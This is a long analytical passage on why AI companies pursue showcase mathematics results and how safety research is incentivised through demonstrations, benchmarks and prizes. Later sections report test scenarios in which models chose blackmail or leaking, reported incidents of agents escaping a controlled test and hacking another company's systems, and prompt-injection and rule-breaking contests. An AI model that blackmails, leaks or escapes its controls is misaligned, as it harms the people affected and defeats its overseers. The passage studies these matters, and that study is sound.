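Hardt concedes most of the criticism. He is particularly persuaded by the claim that benchmarks serve industry and give large companies a structural advantage. Elsewhere in the book, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems published online, he writes that the case against benchmarks is clear. But he argues that they have driven progress and that scientists should find out why. The ImageNot result helps with part of that question by showing that a leaderboard can pick out methods that do well on pictures nobody had used before. It cannot show whether sorting pictures deserved so much of the field's attention, because every design in the experiment came from people who had already chosen to work on it.

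## Showcase results at the leading AI companies

Few people outside AI know what a score on MMLU means, but almost anyone is impressed when a machine beats a world champion or solves a problem that defeated mathematicians for a century. AI companies publicise such feats, known as showcase results, as signs of what their systems can do. A company may choose a line of research because a success would make headlines, or it may use the headlines to advertise abilities it was developing anyway.

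### Games and a biology exam

DeepMind moved away from Go after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, after a win over the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said that he turned to predicting the shapes of proteins soon after the Lee match because he thought the techniques were ready. He had been interested in proteins since he was a student, so the match probably raised his estimate of p, the chance of success, without changing which problems interested him.

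OpenAI spent more than two years on a system that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The system lost two matches to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019, with a restricted choice of characters. OpenAI then stopped the public matches. Its researchers had expected such long games to need new methods, but they reported that an existing algorithm worked much better than expected with enough computing power. That lesson fit OpenAI's strategy of scaling up language models, although it had released GPT-2, an early one, two months before the final match. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, but nobody outside the two companies can say whether the victory helped.

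In mid-2022 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school students take for university credit, without being trained specifically for it. He expected this to take two or three years. That September he watched the model later released as GPT-4 answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave its written answers the top mark. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August, so the challenge could have had little influence on what the model learned.

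### The 2025 Olympiad

Mathematics then became the main field for showcase results. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems over two days and awards medals by score. In 2024 DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with two programs. One, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* notes that more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

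In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary English. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, just after the closing ceremony, based on grading by three former medallists. DeepMind announced its result two days later, after the contest's official graders had marked its proofs. The organisers had asked companies not to take attention from the students, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said publicly that his company had respected the request. OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony ended.

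The dispute was about publicity, but OpenAI's researchers described the Olympiad result as a product of general research. Noam Brown, one of a core team of three, said that the result surprised many people inside the company and came from new techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check. His colleague Alexander Wei said the model was a general one that they had not built for mathematics contests. Both men were promoting their own result, but the small team and their colleagues' surprise suggest that OpenAI had not reorganised itself around winning a medal.

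### Navier–Stokes and the credit dispute

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Futurism reported that the company called it the first time AI had independently solved "a prominent open problem central to a field".

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's system proved that the breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this the most important proof AI had yet produced,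 by a significant margin.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open ones. They set up groups of agents, copies of the model that could run code and message each other, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. Nearly a hundred agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about fifty hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and passed the best ideas from each group to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put it into Lean and check it.

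The rumours were wrong. The mathematicians behind them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had solved a version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium problem. OpenAI had reacted to a proof of feasibility that did not exist. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting the motive: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

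Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned of from him and Alpöge, Axios reported. He wrote that he was not accusing anyone, but asked whether the drafts they had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. OpenAI denied looking at their data but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, told reporters that OpenAI's solution of the Euler problem was quite different from theirs but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, according to Scientific American. The similarity alone does not show a leak, because the Clay Institute's official statement already contained versions with an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave all of them to its agents. The agents' logs might settle the question, but OpenAI had not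 released them when TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* appeared.

The two sides also disagree about their private calls. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge from authorship and then asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck apologised for the remark. He says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof.

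Bubeck's first message to Alpöge is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the quarrel is. He offered the two men "all the academic accolades" for the result, and OpenAI did not claim the prize. The scientists Merton described fight for priority, but OpenAI was ready to give much of it away, presumably because it wanted credit for the model and the mathematicians wanted credit for the theorem. It may also have feared a dispute over priority, since it still believed the two men had solved the same problem.

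### Results that individuals started

One of Anthropic's showcase results concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a project to put a proof into Lean. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also runs a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how much of that work Claude could do. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) says Claude got further than he expected. In 11 days, Claude's agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

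In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post congratulating Anthropic, Buzzard pointed out that Claude had formalised a 1995 account of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while he was formalising a more modern proof. The theorem was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 challenges for computer-checked mathematics. Any formalised proof would have completed the list, though mathematicians might have found a modern one more useful.

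Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. On the same day Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since his student days and guided the search himself, starting from a simpler setting.

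His case is the closest in recent AI to Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet". A mathematician had loved a problem for years, and when a tool arrived that might solve it, he used it. He may not have planned it as a showcase for Anthropic, although the company gained from it. The proof also leaves out what many mathematicians most want. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

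### Display

The simplest explanation for these results is that companies want to impress investors, recruits and rivals. OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing the Navier–Stokes proof support this. The company said it wanted "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models" and that the world should know what to expect from the next ones. Willison thought OpenAI had heard of a rival's success and seen a chance to show off its latest model.

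There is less evidence about investors. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University, noticed that OpenAI announced the unit distance result on the day its plans to sell shares to the public were reported. Simanaitis (2026), in *Mathematics, A.I., and the Leiden Declaration Part 2*, quotes his complaint about a "flashy promotional video" that came without the information needed to judge the result. The timing is weak evidence, because OpenAI makes announcements nearly every week. There is almost no public evidence about recruits, though mathematicians who watched these results would know which companies had the best tools.

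The wish to show off results can explain which problem OpenAI attacked in the first week of September, and why it was in such a hurry. But staff had started training the model before they heard the rumour, and the decision to train it must have come earlier. The effort was also cheap by the company's standards. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Epoch AI has estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, or nearly $14 million a day. Even if the proof cost $10 million, that would equal about 17 hours of research computing at the 2024 rate, and the budget has surely grown since. A company can attract a great deal of attention by spending that little, without changing the direction of its research.

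Later work on open problems was cheaper still. In October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000, so the 372 results would have cost $37,000 to $372,000 in total. If each failure cost as much as a success, all the attempts together would have cost $0.4 million to $4 million.

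Critics worry that companies will choose questions that flatter their models and matter little to mathematics. The October results only partly support this. By Leech and colleagues' count, 90 of the problems were on a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, though AI systems compiled that list, and at least three of the results were of the highest theoretical interest. OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, a figure an advertiser would have reason to omit, but it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

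### Answers that a computer can check

A different explanation is that mathematics is good training material. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, describes the reasoning. A computer can check a proof written in Lean without human help, so a company can generate enormous numbers of problems, let a model try them, and reward it for each correct proof. DeepSeek trained R1 in much the same way. Harmonic, a start-up that uses Lean for this kind of training, raised $75 million from investors in 2024 at a valuation of $325 million, according to The Information.

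This is a good reason to train models on mathematics but not to attempt the most famous problems. A model learns from a problem when some of its attempts succeed and others fail, because training then reinforces what the successful attempts did. R1's base model, for instance, could already solve some competition questions before this training began. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in, for one success on Navier–Stokes. A company that wanted only training material would do better with thousands of obscure exercises.

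Intermediate steps weaken this objection somewhat. The Fermat project produced tens of thousands of smaller, computer-checked theorems, and Anthropic could in principle train a model on them, though nothing public shows that it did. The 2025 Olympiad result also fits badly, since Brown said the attraction was that a long proof in English is hard to check.

Automatic checking helps companies both show off results and train models, which makes the two explanations difficult to separate. Boyle needed respectable witnesses for his air pump experiments, but anyone with a computer can check the Riemann proof in Lean without trusting Anthropic. Lean confirms only that the proof proves the statement as written in Lean. Specialists still have to confirm that this statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, and nobody had done so for the October release when Leech and colleagues wrote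 four days later.

### Carry-over to other work

Companies could also pursue mathematics because the methods help elsewhere, in products or in AI research itself. The history of AlphaGo gives this some support, since AlphaProof used a descendant of its learning algorithm, with Lean in place of the rules of Go. David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo work, hoped to move from checking mathematical truths to checking physical ones, according to The Star's *Is math the path to chatbots that don't make stuff up?* (2024). Google also began selling a faster version of its Olympiad system less than two weeks after announcing the medal. That version reached only the bronze standard, but it was recognisably the same technology.

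"Carry-over" can mean two things. Training on mathematics might make a model better at other work, as Harmonic's founders predict in Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*, where they compare their models to people who are good at mathematics and often do well in other quantitative fields. Or a general improvement might make a model better at everything, including mathematics. In that case, mathematical ability would be a good indicator of progress without causing it, so a company could skip every famous problem and end up with the same model.

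Most of the 2026 results seem to come from general improvement in the models. OpenAI had not trained its September model specially for fluid dynamics, and Bubeck said that the team had no research-level knowledge of the subject. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a general research model about as capable as its Claude Fable 5.1, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The site also reported that the first agents lost track of the project as it grew, and that their code, excluding boilerplate, made up only about 7 percent of the finished proof. The work recovered when the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group had built with colleagues. It keeps every statement in one tree, so each agent can see what has been proved and what is still missing.

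A method for keeping dozens of agents on the same job would be useful far beyond mathematics. In November Anthropic retold the Fermat story in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, a publication about managing such teams. But the platform is a way of organising work, and its value to other projects doesn't depend on whether proving theorems made Claude more intelligent.

Williams leaves open whether the Riemann proof is a sign that AI is close to superintelligence or whether the ability behind it extends little beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. In the second case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. He also suggests that proving such theorems resembles the optimisation needed to improve AI models. If the ability is narrow but helps with that optimisation, it would still apply to the subject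 AI companies care about most.

An investor has little reason to care about the Riemann hypothesis unless she expects the same ability to earn money elsewhere. Showcase results in mathematics therefore work only if people believe that mathematical ability carries over to other tasks, and they would work equally well for a while if that belief were wrong. A company would talk confidently about general reasoning whether or not mathematics helped its other products, so such talk is weak evidence that it does.

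### The comparison with software

Code can be tested automatically, like a proof, but software engineering earns far more money than mathematics and attracts less wonder. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude Code, its programming tool, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. By February 2026 the rate was above $2.5 billion a year, or nearly $7 million a day. A day or two of sales at that rate would probably have paid for the computing behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

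If showcase results set the direction of research, a company without one should have felt pressure to catch up. Anthropic announced no Olympiad medal in July 2025, when its two main rivals did, and it kept concentrating on programming. A year later its models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic surely did not ignore mathematics in training, but this suggests that a company can build a model capable of headline mathematical results without chasing headlines.

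Coding tools also moved into mathematics. The agents on the Fermat project ran on a system based on Claude Code, and OpenAI's staff used Codex to merge their different groups' ideas on Navier–Stokes. A proof in Lean is a computer program, and 13 million lines of Lean is a very large software project. In these cases, a profitable product seems to have made the showcase possible, whereas defenders of mathematical research usually say that the research helps produce profitable products.

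Companies also showcase software results, so the contrast with mathematics is not absolute. In September 2025 OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems in the world finals of the main university programming contest, and the company publicised this much as it had publicised its Olympiad result. But few customers buy a programming tool because of a contest, since they can try it on their own code and cancel if it disappoints them. Mathematics has fewer paying customers, so companies rely more on famous theorems to persuade people of their models' abilities. A company could rationally spend a little on proving such theorems even if nearly all its research served software.

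### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Spending on mathematics that jumps after a rival's news or before a share sale, then falls | Dates of announcements, and OpenAI's admission that a rumour started the Navier–Stokes effort, but no budgets |
| Automatic checking | Much more computing spent on obscure checkable problems than on famous ones | DeepSeek's account of R1, but little about how leading American companies divide their training |
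| Carry-over | Two models trained alike, except that one also trains on mathematics, then compared on software and other work | Statements by staff, but no full-scale comparison of this kind from the leading companies |

The carry-over experiment would be the most informative, but only the companies can run it on their best models. The companies probably already have rough answers, because their engineers have to decide what goes into each training run. Publishing those answers would show rivals which ingredients were worth paying for.

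Insiders have said more about why they attempted particular problems than about how their companies divide money and staff. Altman's remark about curiosity and Bubeck's message to Alpöge are useful because neither was a polished corporate statement, but both concern a single week in September 2026. Publicly traded companies have to report their total research spending, but not how much of it went to mathematics and how much to software.

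## Using the same incentive for safety research

A company whose model proves a famous theorem can expect headlines, and perhaps recruits and customers. A team that stops a model from lying to its users gets much less attention, partly because it has little to show. Some people who worry about AI have concluded that safety work needs the same attractions as capability work. They have tried alarming demonstrations, safety benchmarks, prizes and puzzles. Most of these raise R, the reward for success, in the sum p × R + E − K, while a good puzzle raises E, the enjoyment.

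### The Franck Report

People who stage an alarming demonstration want their audience to see that a technology is or could be dangerous. The best-known proposal for one came from the Manhattan Project. In June 1945, a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed showing it first to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and would give it up if other countries agreed to joint supervision.

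The Franck Report argued that every great power would dread nuclear war, so only mistrust could prevent an agreement to avoid it. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would create that mistrust. The report did not rule out using the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The Franck Report also acknowledged a problem with its own proposal to demonstrate the atomic bomb. If no agreement followed at once, the demonstration would give an unlimited arms race a flying start. The report reasoned that anyone pessimistic about an agreement should therefore want the United States to reveal nothing for as long as possible, so that other countries would have to rely on guesswork, without knowing that the "thing does work". It estimated that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union took four.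 A demonstration meant to frighten people also proves that the weapon is feasible and shows anyone it impresses that the weapon is worth having.

Five days later Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton replied for the government's scientific panel in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They wrote that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, although they claimed no special competence in political or military problems. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee that the panel advised agreed with it on 21 June.

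Franck's committee wanted to frighten governments into an agreement after the war, while the panel wanted to make Japan surrender. An explosion in a desert might have achieved one aim without the other. Compton accepted that the world needed a warning. In a note he attached to Franck's report, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he complained that if nobody used the bomb in the war, the world would have "no adequate warning". He evidently thought only a real attack would be alarming enough.

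Nobody tried Franck's proposal. The closest the American armed forces came was a pair of tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, held in front of journalists and foreign observers. OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, recounts that the first bomb missed its aiming point and sank only three ships, while most observers were too far away to see the targets. The press concluded that the atomic bomb was "just another weapon". A second test, underwater, impressed them much more. Time magazine reported that the Soviet observer Simon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project, shrugged at the first cloud and said, "Not so much." According to the National Security Archive, he told an American scientist that the tests' purpose was "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were "not afraid".

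He would probably have said so whatever he felt. The world had also known about Hiroshima for almost a year by then, so Bikini is a poor test of what a first demonstration might have done. But it illustrates a risk of frightening people on purpose, because an audience that expected something worse may be reassured.

### Demonstrations of misbehaving AI

Most people who stage alarming demonstrations of AI want to change what officials and the public believe about it. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, has tried this in test briefings. Its staff give a group a simple cipher and a minute or two to think about how to solve it. The group then watches DeepSeek's R1 try one idea after another on the same cipher, usually finishing much faster than people do. A staff member wrote that participants often begin by insisting that AI can't be creative and stop raising this objection after the demonstration,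 although many would probably still say that it can't. An earlier version with a graduate-level mathematics problem had much less effect because the audience could not follow the problem.

The cipher shows what a model can do, while other demonstrations show a model behaving badly. Researchers invent a situation in which blackmail or a leak would serve the model's purposes, and record what it does. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, collected 100 such decisions from each of about twenty models. Mistral's Large model chose blackmail or leaking 85 percent of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini 1 percent. A presenter could therefore frighten or reassure an audience by choosing the model, and an audience that sees one conversation cannot tell how typical it was.

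Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even an honest presenter may fail to persuade a knowledgeable optimist. She can look at the code and training data behind any demonstration and say that of course the model did that. Algorithms follow their instructions, so nothing they do is surprising in hindsight, and a person who isn't surprised sees no reason to change her mind. She may also disagree for another reason, such as thinking that nobody would be stupid enough to switch on a system that could kill large numbers of people, or that a government would stop them.

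If Byrnes is right, demonstrations can correct people who underestimate what AI can do, but they will do little for people who already know what it can do and don't expect it to turn against humanity and succeed, since nobody can stage a takeover to convince them. Byrnes still thinks demonstrations are worth making, because some viewers do learn something new. Some of his readers were more hopeful. One replied that the question was what proportion of important officials a demonstration would sway, and that a vivid enough demonstration could convince even a quite sceptical viewer. This is plausible, since a minister is more likely than a machine learning specialist to underestimate what AI can do.

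There is little direct evidence about AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts were slightly more concerned after reading excerpts from writing on AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Reading an excerpt is much less vivid than watching a machine, so the survey shows only that experts don't change their minds easily.

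### Incidents and resignations

Real incidents avoid part of Byrnes's objection because they show what people and institutions did, as well as the software. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI has said that its agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. Someone who had trusted AI companies to notice such things could learn from this that they might not, which no staged demonstration could have taught her. OpenAI later published more cases of its agents misbehaving, 19 in all by mid-October according to Fortune (October 2026). This is close to Robert Boyle's recommendation that experimenters report their failures, though OpenAI still decides which cases to publish.

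Even so, public opinion moved little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent a month earlier. The margin of error was 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the change is a little over 4 points, so the whole rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published ten days later, found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the incidents of the summer.

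The same Quinnipiac poll found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But even after widely reported cases of AI agents acting on their own, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more worried about such agents. Both polls cover the general public, and the incidents may have had more effect on the much smaller number of people who run laboratories or write laws.

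In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent within a decade. Someone who resigns gives up a salary, so a resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a demonstration, which may bring its makers funding. It is weaker evidence about AI, because outsiders learn what an insider believes but cannot check his reasons. It also persuades people only if they learn the reason for it, which Joseph Rotblat had to hide when he left Los Alamos.

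The polls cannot separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of the incidents. By the time of the Reuters poll, 69 percent of respondents had also followed news of AI companies calling for slower development. Fifty-five percent thought slowing down would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, but a single poll cannot show which of these events, if any, persuaded them.

Alarming demonstrations pose a problem for researchers choosing projects, because people reward the alarm. A team that tests ten models and finds one that blackmails its users will get attention for that one, and little for explaining why the other nine did not. Franck's problem also returns if a demonstration shows a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, because rivals learn that the ability is achievable. Publicising bad behaviour carries less of this risk, since no company wants a model that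 blackmails its customers.

### How much of a safety score is capability

A benchmark gives every model the same test, which removes some of the presenter's freedom. If safety had respected benchmarks, researchers could win credit by improving a safety score, just as others do by improving an accuracy score. This fails if the safety score goes up whenever a model becomes more capable. Companies could then present general gains in capability as progress in safety, a practice called safetywashing.

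Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this could happen. They collected the scores of 26 language models tuned for conversation on a dozen capability tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used a standard statistical method to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the scores, so they called it each model's capabilities score.

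Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, adjusted the scales so that a higher score always meant safer, and compared the models' safety and capability rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

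| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Users' votes, used as a measure of alignment with human preferences (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Treating people alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
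| Resisting human-written attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. One of the worst results was for ETHICS. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and contributed the idea for the paper, had led the team that made it. The large correlations are convincing, but the small ones are imprecise. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings will often show a correlation of 30 percent in either direction by chance, and the effective number of models is smaller because several came from the same families.

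The way people score a test can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, as when it rains on 70 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence in its answers, the score works out as

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

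A model that is right 70 percent of the time, with 70 percent confidence, is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that is right 95 percent of the time, with 80 percent confidence, is less well calibrated, but its score is 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, which is much better. The second half of the formula rewards accuracy and does not measure honesty about uncertainty. Across the language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used a measure based on the first half alone, the correlation was 20.1 percent.

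They describe three ways in which safetywashing happens. People tend to count anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, companies under public pressure report whichever safety scores make them look good, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. Their evidence for these is a few examples, such as Google DeepMind reporting as a safety result a score that the makers of the test had included only for comparison. The correlations show that safetywashing would be easy, but they are little evidence of how common it is.

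A property with a high correlation can still be valuable, since users are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. But a property that improves whenever companies train larger models will improve without help from safety researchers, who could work on properties that won't. Ren and colleagues add that overall risk can rise while many safety scores improve, because larger models also contain more knowledge about weapons.

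In the two-project example, a badly chosen safety benchmark would make the capability project even more attractive to the researcher. After the feasibility proof, the capability project is worth 45 to her and the safety project 13. Suppose that a new safety leaderboard adds 40 to the reward of any project that raises a model's score. If only the safety project raises the score, its value rises to 25 and the gap narrows from 32 to 20. If the score tracks capability, both projects raise it. The safety project is still worth 25, but the capability project is worth 69 because its chance of success is twice as high, so the gap grows to 44.

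### Newer tests of the result

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores hardly differed or the answers were hard to score reliably. The models' rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour matched their rankings on capability tests more closely than they matched one another. The main findings held for both older and newer models.

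This supports Ren and colleagues less than it seems to. More capable models did worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, so a company could not use those scores to pass off a more capable model as a safer one. The problem with the bias tests is closer to safetywashing. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may just reason badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning scores than with other measures of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies include in recent commercial releases.

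Results on refusal benchmarks were different. Some of these benchmarks check that a model refuses harmful requests, and others check that it doesn't refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, so a company that reported both would have trouble improving both scores just by training a larger model. Reporting both would also expose a model that refuses everything, since it would get full marks on the first kind and none on the second.

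Wang and colleagues found the same trick at work in a test for agents. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. In the collection, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches them all and is right 52.7 percent of the time, which gives it

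2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

A comparison of 18 models on three tests of agent safety produced three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

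Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with two standard tests and found that it correlated with success at ordinary tasks but not consistently with safety. In the scenarios about blackmail and leaks, the more knowledgeable of the first 21 models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When newer models brought the total to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when 18 models were tested. These changes are a reason to distrust any small study of this kind, and to treat "about half" as a description of the benchmarks and models of 2024. Still, tests of what agents do seem to correlate less with capability than tests of what models know, which leaves safety researchers something to improve that scale alone won't.

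### Prizes

Unlike a benchmark, which rewards researchers only if other people care about the score, a prize pays them directly. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small American nonprofit, offered prizes for ideas on how to make an AI system report what it knows even when no human can check the answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including smaller awards, it spent $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. The judges looked for a case in which each proposal would fail, so the contest took up specialists' time, and entrants could not easily tell how close they were to a solution.

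The Inverse Scaling Prize, which researchers from New York University and elsewhere ran later that year, had a clearer test. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might reveal problems that would get worse as models grew. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none won first or second prize. Researchers at Google then tried the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, and on six it had begun to recover in the largest models. The contest had mostly found temporary weaknesses, which Ren and colleagues say safety researchers should leave for scaling to fix.

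The Center for AI Safety, where many of Ren's colleagues worked, later ran a $250,000 contest for safety benchmarks called SafeBench. Three entries won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each. One of the top winners, AgentDojo, tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, and Wang and colleagues used it as one of their benchmarks. AgentDojo appeared only about three months after the contest opened, so its makers had probably started work without the prize as a motive. Another top winner, Cybench, tests how well AI can break into computer systems. Companies use it to judge whether their models are dangerous, but anyone who wants a model to be better at hacking can use the same score.

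Prizes drew the most people when entrants could see at once whether they had succeeded. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan, with Britain's AI Security Institute, invited the public to make 22 AI agents break their own rules. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The prizes came to about $170,000, or less than $100 per entrant, so most people must have come for the fun or the ranking. The organisers found little relation between how well an agent resisted and how capable it was, so companies could not improve their results just by building larger models. The contest's weakness is that it rewarded finding faults but not fixing them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge favoured repairs, but repairs to a program are much easier to check than repairs to a model's behaviour.

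None of these contests had a rotating schedule like the Royal Agricultural Society's, so nobody can say how much of the work would have happened without them. The prizes were also small compared with what capability work pays. The researcher in the two-project example would return to safety work only if prizes raised its reward from 60 to about 167.

### Interpretability as an attractive problem

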